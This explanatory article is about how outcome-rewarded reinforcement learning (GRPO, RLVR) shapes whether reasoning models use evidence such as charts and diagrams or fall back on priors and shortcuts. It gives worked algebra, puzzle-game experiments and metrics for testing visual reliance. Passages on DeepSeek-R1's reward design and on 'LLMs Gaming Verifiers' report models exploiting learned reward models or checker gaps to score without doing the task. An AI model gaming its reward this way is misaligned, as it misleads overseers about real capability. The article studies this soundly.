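# Outcome-rewarded reasoning training and the use of evidence by AI models

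## Training on final answers, and what it means to use evidence

In outcome-rewarded training, an AI model attempts a question several times, and a program rewards the attempts that end in the correct answer. Developers apply it mostly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but the steps themselves are not rewarded. Many questions come with material that should settle the answer, such as an image, a document or a web search result, but a model can sometimes answer correctly without it. Researchers have therefore asked whether this training teaches models to use such material or to bypass it, and whether they could tell which had happened from a rising score.

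In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) how many steps separate point B from point C on a staircase-shaped path in a chart. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini all gave the correct answer, four. They may have followed the path and counted, or they may have answered four because it is a likely number for a figure of this sort. They may also have seen the chart in their training data, since it comes from a public benchmark. A grader marks the answer right in every case.

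Jiang and colleagues then redrew the chart with data that made the correct answer six. The three models answered ten, four and five. Only one repeated the old answer, and these errors do not show that the models had never read the chart. Across all the redrawn versions of this chart, proprietary models that had solved the original gave the right new answer 27% of the time, a new wrong answer 70% of the time and the old answer 3% of the time. A model that misreads the picture would produce much the same pattern, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot separate memorization from misread marks, random variation or a harder chart. On another chart, which prints the number of seats beside each party, every model they display correctly changed its answer from 47 to 72.

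### A question, several answers, a checker

Training starts with a model that can already write passable answers. The model receives a question and produces several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A checker compares each final answer with a stored solution, or runs the submitted code against tests, and assigns a reward, such as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. When the checker is a rule or a program, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

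A widely used recipe for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question. If answer *i* earned reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose a model answers the staircase question five times, as in this invented example.

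| What the written reasoning does | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the steps along the path | 4 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Remarks that such figures usually have four steps | 4 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Counts along the path and misses a step | 3 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Copies a nearby value from the axis | 10 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Counts in the wrong panel | 5 | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6, about 0.49. A correct answer therefore gets 0.6/0.49 = 1.22, and an incorrect one gets −0.4/0.49 = −0.82.

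The update changes the probabilities of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up an answer. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote, and a negative advantage lowers it. A clipping rule limits the change by removing the incentive to move a probability beyond a set ratio in one update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The remark about what such figures usually show is therefore reinforced as much as the careful count, and the count that missed one step is discouraged as much as the number copied from the axis.

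Because the score is relative, it depends on the other answers in the group. If only one answer in five is correct, its advantage is 2 and the other four get −0.5 each, so training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. If all five are correct, or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal about correctness. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who also sample five answers per question in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, give the chance of a group containing both correct and wrong answers as 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. The model learns most from questions of medium difficulty, because this chance is 94% at p = 0.5 but only about 23% at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95.

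Most recipes add a small reward for format, for example for putting the answer between the right tags. In Ye and colleagues' set-up, this reward makes up half the total. Once all five answers follow the format, they all receive the same format reward, which cancels out of the formula. The advantages are then the same as those in the table and depend only on correctness.

### Where the method came from

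GRPO was designed to reduce the computing resources needed for training. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually receive. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network and used the group average as the baseline instead. Its rewards still came from a learned reward model, a network that scores answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, replaced the reward model with a verification function and introduced the name RLVR. The function gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training used PPO and roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction-following.

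*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined GRPO with rule-based rewards and applied them directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, during training. The paper states that the reward was given "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". The developers chose this approach because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model. They also avoided learned reward models, including those that give process rewards for intermediate steps, because models in large-scale training find ways to score well on them without doing the task well.

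Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) spread quickly. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a leading way to improve language models on mathematics and code, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls it the dominant one for reasoning. According to *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it is now also common for models that take images. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) applies it to a model with under a billion parameters that can query a search engine.

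A competition mathematics question usually contains everything needed to solve it, so the model has no separate source to neglect. That changed when the training spread to questions about photographs or search results, which do come with a separate source, but the reward still did not account for it.

### Evidence, priors and shortcuts

The *evidence* is the part of the input meant to settle the question, such as a chart, passage, search result, or tool output. The *prior* is the answer the model would give from its earlier training if the evidence were missing. A *shortcut* is a way to get the right answer on the training or test questions without using the intended evidence. *Grounding*, a term used mainly for images, means that an answer depends on the right part of the evidence.

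A model can reasonably rely on a prior, just as a person reading a smudged label on a map uses their knowledge of which towns lie nearby. The problem arises when the evidence contradicts the prior and the model follows the prior anyway, and an ordinary test may seldom include such cases.

Some shortcuts don't rely on a prior. Cho and colleagues examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks, most of them built to test whether models combine several images, and found that 21.2% of the questions can be answered from a single image and another 3.0% from the wording alone. A model that answers a question from one image when it was meant to compare several has used visual evidence but skipped the comparison. A check that hides all the images at once would miss this, which is why the definition of grounding refers to the right part of the evidence.

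### Three claims that need separate support

Reports of progress often conflate three claims: the score rose, the model's answers depend on the evidence at test time, and the model improved by learning from the evidence.

Even showing that training raised a model's score takes some care. When Tu and colleagues reran published comparisons, giving the trained and untrained models the same prompts and number of attempts, several well-known gaps shrank or disappeared. If the gain is real, researchers still need to remove or alter the evidence at test time and check whether the answers get worse to show that the answers depend on it. Showing that the improvement came from the evidence requires changing the training.

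Ye and colleagues trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters for 100 GRPO steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 17.5% to about 41%. When they replaced the test diagrams with gray canvases, the trained model's accuracy fell to about 11%, barely above the untrained model's 9% in the same test, so the trained model needed the diagrams. Yet blind training, which used gray canvases in place of the training diagrams, still produced roughly half of the improvement when the model was tested with real diagrams.

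A model might learn to apply a theorem more reliably, or to carry a calculation through to the end, by practising on questions whose diagrams it cannot see. At test time, it still needs the diagram to find out which angle is 40 degrees. In that case, training has improved what the model does with visual information but may not have improved its ability to extract that information.

How much models depend on the evidence at test time also varies with the question. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models ordinary benchmark questions with and without the images. Accuracy was 40% to 69% with the images and 5% to 9% without them. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about the function of a chart's layers, and they still chose correctly 78% to 92% of the time with the chart removed.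 A high score on questions like these is poor evidence that a model read the chart.

Singla and colleagues also used GRPO to train a small model on questions written to require the image. Its accuracy rose on all four phrasings they tested and on images from outside the training set, and they conclude that training can partly remove a model's reliance on text. Models hardly ever answer these questions correctly without the image, so the increase is good evidence that the trained model relies less on text at test time. Showing that the training images caused the improvement would also require a comparison with a model trained without them.

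### Shortcuts before reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers ran into this problem well before anyone rewarded written reasoning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a range of failures as shortcut learning, in which models learn decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or merely different conditions. One image classifier recognized cows on grass but missed them elsewhere because it had learned to use grass as a sign of a cow. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from some hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

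A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows why ordinary testing does not catch such rules. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could sort these pictures equally well by shape, which was the intended rule, by the number of white pixels, or by position. Testing it on more pictures made the same way could not reveal which rule it had learned, because all three gave the same answers. When the researchers moved the objects around, the network's accuracy dropped to chance, which showed that it had relied on position.

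This has also happened for years in visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about images. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) trained one version of its model on the questions alone, and it reached 17.15% accuracy, against 19.43% for the best version with images. People who guessed without seeing the images scored 7.86%, so the question-only model had presumably learned patterns in the dataset's answers as well as common sense.

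Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that many answers in the most widely used visual question answering dataset could be guessed from the wording of the question. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, largely because the people who wrote the questions could see the pictures and asked about things in them. Goyal and colleagues then had workers find, where possible, a similar image for which the same question had a different answer. A model that sees only the wording must get at least one of each pair wrong. On this balanced set, the score of the strongest system they tested, trained on the old data, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Retraining it on an equal amount of balanced data raised its score by about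 two points.

Balancing still left the training and test questions with similar answer frequencies, so models could still gain accuracy by favoring answers that were common in training. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, therefore re-sorted the data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. For example, "tennis" was the most common answer to sports questions in training, and "skiing" was the most common in the test. Accuracy fell sharply for every existing model they tried. Even on the balanced version of the dataset, the system that had led in the earlier study dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%.

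This is a harsh test because the prior now lowers accuracy instead of raising it. Even a model that looked at the picture and relied on answer frequency only in doubtful cases would lose points. The same system also still scored well above a question-only model, which got 16%. The drop shows how much these models relied on priors, but saying that they ignored the images would be an overstatement.

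All of these systems learned from questions paired with reference answers, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering. Shortcuts are therefore not unique to RLVR, and finding one in an RLVR-trained model does not show that the reward caused it. What reinforcement learning adds is still an open question.

Part of the answer depends on whether RLVR mostly makes a model better at selecting among answers it could already produce or also lets it reach new ones, a dispute that Tu and colleagues review. In some studies, the original model narrows or closes the gap to the trained one when both get the same number of attempts, which suggests that RLVR mostly improves selection. In others, longer training or differently shaped rewards yield solutions that repeated sampling from the original model does not recover. If RLVR mostly improves selection, its effect on the use of evidence should depend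 on what the model already does and on which of its habits the training questions reward. Training would strengthen whichever habits often succeed on those questions, whether guessing or reading the evidence.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, argue from the form of the training update that a reward for the final answer lets a model succeed through spurious correlations or language priors. Their argument establishes that the reward permits these shortcuts, but experiments are needed to show whether models come to rely on them. Even the results of one group, Ye and colleagues, are mixed. Long training on ordinary geometry problems weakened a model's ability to locate named points in an image, but the same kind of reward improved that ability when the problems could not be solved without looking at the image.

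## Why a final-answer reward cannot tell reading from guessing

A final-answer reward gives the same reward to a lucky guess as to a careful count. What training strengthens depends on how often reading and guessing each succeed, and these rates may differ. Training therefore doesn't necessarily favor guessing, even though guessing is easier.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies how language models reach correct answers on science benchmarks. It conjectures that RLVR encourages models to guess an answer and then check it, but does not claim causality. A little algebra shows when to expect RLVR to have this effect and when to expect the opposite.

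### Two strategies and one reward

Suppose a model has only two ways of answering. With probability p it reads the evidence, and it is then correct with probability a. Otherwise it guesses from its prior and is correct with probability g. A single adjustable parameter θ sets p through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into a probability. A correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, so the expected reward is simply the model's accuracy:

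J = pa + (1 − p)g

Only p depends on θ, and the derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). Therefore

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(a − g)

Training moves θ in whichever direction raises J. Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the direction depends only on the sign of a − g. The model learns to read more if reading succeeds more often than guessing on the training questions, and less if guessing succeeds more often.

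Suppose a model reads half the time (p = 0.5) and is correct in 55% of the cases where it reads. If the answers to its training questions are so predictable that its guesses are correct 65% of the time, the derivative is 0.25 × (0.55 − 0.65) = −0.025, so training moves the model away from reading. If its guesses are correct only 5% of the time, the derivative is 0.25 × (0.55 − 0.05) = +0.125, so training moves it towards reading, five times as strongly. The reward and the model's skill at reading are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the questions.

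As the model gradually stops reading, its accuracy on the predictable questions rises from 60% to 65%, so a developer who tracked only the training score would see steady progress. On the unpredictable questions, the same change would lower its accuracy from 30% to 5%.

A training set can contain both kinds of question. If a share m of them is unpredictable, guessing succeeds at an average rate of 0.65 − 0.60m, which falls below 0.55 once m exceeds one sixth. Beyond that point the direction of training reverses, provided that the model cannot tell the two kinds apart. If it can, it may learn to guess on the predictable questions and read on the unpredictable ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) found similar sorting in a controlled study. Reinforcement learning led the model to use the reasoning pattern that best suited each problem, so a training set skewed towards one type of problem also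 skewed the model towards the pattern that suited that type.

### The same algebra in the literature

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derived the equivalent result for GRPO, with correct and incorrect reasoning as the two strategies. In the notation used here, and for large groups, the expected advantage is (1 − p)(a − g)/σ for an answer that came from reading and −p(a − g)/σ for one that came from guessing, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the model trained on predictable questions, these values are −0.10 for reading and +0.10 for guessing. For the same model on unpredictable questions, they are +0.55 and −0.55. Dividing by σ changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

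One paper proves that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely, assuming that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. The paper calls this assumption logical coherence, and it is plausible in mathematics. In the paper's experiments, another model judged the reasoning, and an attempt counted as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that standard, an RLVR-trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But where flawed reasoning or guessing leads to correct answers more often than correct reasoning does, the same formulas show that GRPO makes correct reasoning less likely.

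*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for checkers that make mistakes. It shows that training helps if the checker accepts good solutions at a higher rate than bad ones, and harms if the rate is lower. If a "good" solution is one in which the model read the evidence, then a lucky guess is a false positive, a wrong answer after reading is a false negative, and the difference between the two rates is a − g. Even a checker that judges every answer correctly can therefore be a poor test of whether the model read the evidence.

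They tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python code and corrupting its rewards by a controlled amount. Validation accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. This supports the algebra, though the corruption was artificial and did not involve evidence. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies a setup closer to ordinary training. On tasks that required inferring a general rule, optimization against an imperfect checker increasingly reinforced shortcuts that the checker accepted, and models used shortcuts more often on harder tasks. That fits the formula, since difficulty lowers a and may leave g unchanged. However, these shortcuts exploited a gap in the checker rather than a prior.

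### When reading and guessing do equally well

If a = g, the derivative is zero, so accuracy does not depend on p. A model could then stop reading altogether without changing its score on such questions, so the reward does nothing to preserve reading.

In practice p changes because training uses a limited number of sampled answers. Guessing happens to do better in some batches and reading in others, and each chance difference shifts the balance a little. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes equally rewarded solutions under GRPO as neutrally stable, meaning that chance makes the model drift among them until it settles on one or a few. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population without being any fitter.

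When the model also has a third, worse option, training favors whichever of reading and guessing is already more common, even if both succeed equally often. Suppose the model reads 20% of the time, guesses 60% and rambles without answering 20%, and that reading and guessing each succeed 60% of the time. Average accuracy is 48%. In the standard softmax model, the push on each strategy is its share multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average. Reading gets 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 and guessing gets 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072. Both gain at the expense of rambling, but guessing gets three times the push only because it was already more common. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this effect in a small simulation with three equally correct answers. Even when all three started out equally likely, one gained a lead by chance and GRPO increased that lead until the answer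 dominated, while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high.

Some recipes penalize the model for moving away from the reference copy, which can help. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where training ends up if it fully optimizes the reward minus β times the penalty and each strategy keeps a fixed success rate (a for reading, g for guessing). The original odds of reading against guessing are then multiplied by e^((a − g)/β). When a = g, the multiplier is 1, so the penalty keeps the model reading as often as it did at the start. If guessing succeeds ten percentage points more often and the original odds are even, the model still reads 47.5% of the time at β = 1, but only 7.6% at 0.04, the setting in *DeepSeekMath*, and practically never at 0.001, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of the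 small values common in practice.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove more generally that no fixed penalty of this kind can prevent a model from concentrating on a single strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. They argue that this concentration explains why accuracy sometimes collapses late in training, because a model that has lost its alternative strategies can't stay accurate across varied problems.

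### What the two-strategy model leaves out

In practice, a model rarely reaches an answer purely by reading or purely by guessing. It may read one angle from a diagram, assume that another is 90 degrees because it usually is, and calculate correctly from there. The reward then reinforces both the reading and the assumption. The algebra still applies to whole answers, but nobody can cleanly classify each answer as read or guessed.

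A more serious omission is that a and g are not fixed. Besides choosing between reading and guessing, a model can get better at either. Let φ stand for parameters that affect these skills but leave p alone. Then

dJ/dφ = p(da/dφ) + (1 − p)(dg/dφ)

Training improves reading and guessing in proportion to how often the model does each. A model that seldom reads gets little practice at it, so an early lead for guessing can widen. But a model that starts out reading 55% of the charts correctly might pass 65% with practice before it stops reading, and from then on the reward would favor reading. The sign of a − g at the start therefore gives only the initial direction of training, not where it ends.

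How much the skills change seems to vary by task. Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics. The trained models used the patterns with higher success rates more often, while the success rate within a pattern often stayed about the same, most clearly in the number puzzles. Their theory assumes that the success rate within a pattern does not change. That would be a poor assumption for Ye and colleagues' constructed visual tasks, where training made models better at finding a target in an image.

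### When a group of answers teaches anything

The derivative above describes the average update. Under GRPO that average conceals a great deal of silence, because only mixed groups, with both correct and wrong answers, contribute anything. The earlier formula for groups of five extends to any group size G. With q as the chance that an answer is correct, since p now stands for the chance of reading, a group is mixed with probability

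1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

With five answers per group, the chance of a mixed group is only 0.14 at q = 0.97. Larger groups are mixed more often, but unanimous groups remain common on very hard questions. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates that at q = 0.05 and eight answers, about 66% of groups are unanimous, even though the average signal across all groups is not zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) checked the formula in a simulated training run over 6,000 prompts and found that it tracked the share of wasted groups almost perfectly from step to step.

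The same work shows that the strength of a group's update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of answers in the group and k is the number that are correct. For five answers, a split of four to one gives 0.40 and a split of three to two gives 0.49. Whether a group splits at all therefore matters much more than how evenly it splits.

If a model nearly always answers a question correctly from its prior, most groups of its sampled answers to that question are all correct, so they give no training signal for or against reading the evidence. The effects of the few groups with both correct and incorrect answers can still add up over time. In Ye and colleagues' constructed tasks, the average training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, yet accuracy on held-out scenes kept rising through step 75.

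A mixed group does not always reinforce reading. If all five answers were guesses and two happened to be correct, the update reinforces those two guesses. The group can reinforce reading only if at least one answer came from reading and was correct, which has probability 1 − (1 − pa)^G. With a = 0.55 and G = 5, this probability is 80% if the model reads half the time (p = 0.5), but under 3% if it reads one time in a hundred (p = 0.01). Reading can therefore go unrewarded because the model rarely does it, even if it would earn much more reward than guessing.

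### A puzzle world where the prior is known

This is hard to test on a commercial model because nobody knows exactly how strong its prior is or how far a given piece of evidence should move it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing all the training data themselves.

The models play short text games in which the player must get out of a room. Up to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit, and each comes with two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the default tool, the key, works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, only the hammer works. A failed attempt always produces the observation "nothing", so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed world. The reward is 1 if the player gets out within a step limit and 0 otherwise.

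Here the evidence is the record of failures so far, and the prior is what earlier games taught about keys and chests. If a rule changes with probability ν, then after k failures of the default tool an ideal player believes that it has changed with probability

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

where 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, this belief rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

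The best action is a separate question from what the player believes. With one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so switching to the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. A similar threshold determines whether to answer or abstain when a wrong answer is penalized more than an abstention. Under the 5% rule, an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

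Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on nine million games. The scripted player in those games updated its belief by the Bayesian formula above but did not always take the better bet. After k failures, it switched with probability π(k). The models learned to hedge in the same way, and on well-practiced rules they came within two percentage points of the ideal belief on average. The researchers then applied GRPO with a reward for winning, no penalty for moving away from the original model, and no division by the standard deviation.

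The table shows each tool's chance of winning on a last attempt, calculated from the game's rules, alongside the probability the models assigned to switching.

| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Hammer wins | Key wins | Switching before RL | Switching after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 63% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 35% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 25% | 67% | 84% |

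In every row, training moved the model towards the tool with the better chance of winning, as the two-strategy formula predicts. The models could base their choice of tool on the number of failures, and after two failures using the hammer won more often. This is why the reward for winning did not make them persist with the key in general, even though the key works in most games and was therefore used in most of the rewarded ones.

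A single failure is weak evidence, so sticking with the key is the right decision, and the drop from 22% to 10% does not show that the models neglected evidence. The trained models responded more sharply to what they had observed. A second failure raised the probability of switching by 67 points after training, compared with 34 before.

The trained models earned more reward on new problems, closing 74% to 95% of the gap between the original models and the best possible policy. But they did not become better at judging probabilities. Their bets moved away from the ideal belief in both directions, because the reward depends on winning and not on well-calibrated doubt.

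### When the right action is rare

The earlier results depended on the models already trying the hammer at the right moments. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues next made this rare by replacing most of the Bayesian player's games with those of a late player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, too late to matter in the later training. Depending on the mixture, the data showed a switch after two failures in as many as 1 in 23 decisions or as few as 1 in 23,000.

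At 1 in 23, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, the key kept earning rewards and the hammer was rarely tried, and training cut the small probability the models had given to switching by between a quarter and a half. The hammer was still the better choice after two failures, so in the terms used earlier, a exceeded g. Training still made switching less likely because the formula's average includes successes too rare for a limited run to sample, and because what the model learned about keys in other situations also affected its choice in this one.

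In 138 of the 210 runs near the boundary, the model learned to switch tools on none of the nine rules tested. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs and on some of them in the other 19. In the successful runs, the model had evidently learned something general, roughly to try the other tool after the default fails. In one of these runs, it never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 points.

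Which runs succeeded looked like luck, but the odds turned out to be predictable from the original model. Let q_i now be the chance that one attempt at problem i switches at the right moment and wins. If groups have N attempts and each problem appears r times, the expected number of groups with at least one such win is

D = Σ r × (1 − (1 − q_i)^N)

A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80.

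The number of groups predicted success better than the number of winning attempts, because under GRPO a second win adds little to a group that already points towards the hammer. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. When the runs with groups of 256 saw their 400 problems eight times each instead of once, all ten succeeded. Longer training also helped runs learn the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, which had seemed unlearnable. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, against a prediction of 15.1.

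Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, found a similar loss of rare habits in a more abstract model, where reasoning is a path through a branching graph. They illustrate this with the comparison of 3.9 and 3.11. Comparing the digits from left to right gives the right answer, and so does calculating the difference, but only calculation works for a question such as whether 0.8 + 3.1 exceeds 2.11 + 1.0. In a simulation, a basic outcome-rewarded method raised the share of common valid paths from 22% to 94% and cut the share of rare valid paths from 8% to 3%. A version with a penalty for departing from the original model ended with 46% common and 16% rare valid paths, but produced far more invalid paths than the basic method. Bu and colleagues prove that the loss of rare paths is expected in their model, and that discarding problems the common paths already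 solve, or adding the penalty, can counter it.

### How far toy models carry over

The puzzle study is strong evidence that a reward for the final answer does not inherently favor the prior, but much weaker evidence about how often large models come to rely on the prior. The games use a vocabulary of 108 tokens, the largest network has 85 million parameters, and the only evidence is the model's own failed attempts, which are plainly visible in the text. The games therefore don't test perceptual problems, such as making out a faint line in a photograph. The figure of 35 groups is also specific to this game and training recipe. When the researchers changed the recipe in twelve ways, the number of successful groups remained the best predictor, but the number required could change. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many.

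They also did a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained model with seven billion parameters. After one failure, its final version switched tools 95% of the time when its prior was weak and 74% when its prior was strong. Post-training as a whole had made it switch more often. But the model won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, so they could not run the reinforcement learning experiment on it.

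An outcome reward also strengthened the intended method in a setting other than the puzzle game. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols and then rewarded only correct final answers. Reinforcement learning concentrated on valid, reusable steps, while rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, produced many invalid steps that resembled shortcuts.

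*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows a weakness in treating p as a single number. A seven-billion-parameter model was given the code of a function and asked to find inputs that would produce a given output. It could work backwards through the code or try one combination of digits after another. After outcome-rewarded training, it worked backwards in 85% of its answers to problems like those in training, and got about 90% right. On three harder sets it worked backwards less than half the time, and on the hardest its accuracy was 6%. In most failures, it listed combinations endlessly. The model had learned the better strategy without a shortcut, but often dropped it when the problems changed. Adding training problems with a single solution, where working backwards succeeds more reliably, nearly doubled how often the model used that strategy on the harder sets. A model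 that reads its evidence on familiar questions may likewise stop doing so on difficult ones.

To apply the formula to a real training set, a developer needs at least a rough value for g, and could use the model's accuracy with the evidence removed. That accuracy is very low on the questions that Singla and colleagues wrote to require an image, so reading has the advantage under the formula, and reliance on text did fall with training. It is high on the chart questions in *Charts Are Beyond Pixels*, so reading can add little there. The estimate is rough because a model without a chart may answer differently from one that has a chart and ignores it.

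## Tests of whether an answer depends on the evidence

To test whether an answer depends on an image, researchers can keep the question the same and remove the image, replace it with a blank one, swap in the image from another question, or change one fact in it. The measures below come from work on images, but researchers could alter a passage or a search result in the same ways.

### Removing or blanking the image

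The simplest measure is the *blank drop*, which Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define as the accuracy lost when a uniform gray image replaces the real one:

blank drop = Acc_real − Acc_blank

A large drop in performance without the images shows that the model needed something in them. A small drop shows that the model does about as well without the images, but it may still use them when it has them, just as a doctor who guesses from a patient's history that a scan will show pneumonia may still look at the scan.

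Removing an image and blanking it are slightly different tests. A gray canvas keeps the usual layout of the input, which removal does not, but a model can easily recognize it as blank. A model that passes a test with blanks may therefore have learned little more than to recognize them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that cut the rate of confident answers to blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across 15 combinations of model and random seed. The trained models no longer answered questions about blank images, but they still answered some about wrong images of the right kind. They also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

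To detect the shortcut of answering from just one of several images, Cho and colleagues grayed out all but one and calculated how much of the benefit of the full set remained:

recovery ratio = (Acc_one − Acc_text) / (Acc_all − Acc_text)

Acc_text is the accuracy with every image grayed out. Across 23 open models, the median ratio was 0.78 on questions that the study's audit had judged answerable from one image or from the text, and 0.18 on questions that needed more. The gap remained when images from other questions filled the hidden positions, so the gray canvases did not cause it.

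For three models examined closely, 75% to 85% of wrong answers to the questions that needed several images repeated an answer the model had given from a single image. Wrong options picked at random would have matched such an answer 46% to 53% of the time.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

A tempting summary of a blank test is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps without the image. This raw ratio gives credit for guessing, and some benchmarks are much easier to guess than others. Ye and colleagues correct for this with *chance-corrected blind retention*:

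ρ_blind = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

where a_image and a_blind are the accuracies with and without the image, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. A value of 0 means that the model falls to chance without the image, and a value of 1 means that it loses nothing.

They used this measure to audit an untrained three-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks, including BLINK, a test of visual perception, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams.

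| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two benchmarks have similar raw ratios but differ once the ratios are corrected for chance. On BLINK, the model beats chance by 12 points with images and only 3 without them. On MathVerse, it beats chance by 21 points with images and 13 without them, so most of its above-chance performance there does not require the diagram. The 95% intervals for the corrected ratios, 0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK and 0.57 to 0.74 for MathVerse, do not overlap.

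The correction depends on choosing the right value for c. On HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and false descriptions, retention is 0.79 if c is 0, as for free-form answers, but −0.26 if c is 0.5, as for yes/no answers. The ratio also becomes unstable when a model barely beats chance with the image. On one set of multiple-choice questions, InternVL3-9B beat chance by 2.6 points with the image, and its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Finally, c allows only for random guessing, so a model that knows which answers are common can score above c without seeing the image.

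### Swapping in another image

A swapped image looks like ordinary input, so the model has less reason to treat it as a special case. Zafar and colleagues define two measures that compare a model's answers with the real image and with one drawn at random from the same benchmark:

visual reliance score = Acc_real − Acc_shuffled

image sensitivity = share of questions for which a_real ≠ a_shuffled

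where a_real and a_shuffled are the model's two answers. Both accuracies use the correct answer for the original image. The visual reliance score therefore measures how much having the right image helps, while image sensitivity counts every changed answer, right or wrong.

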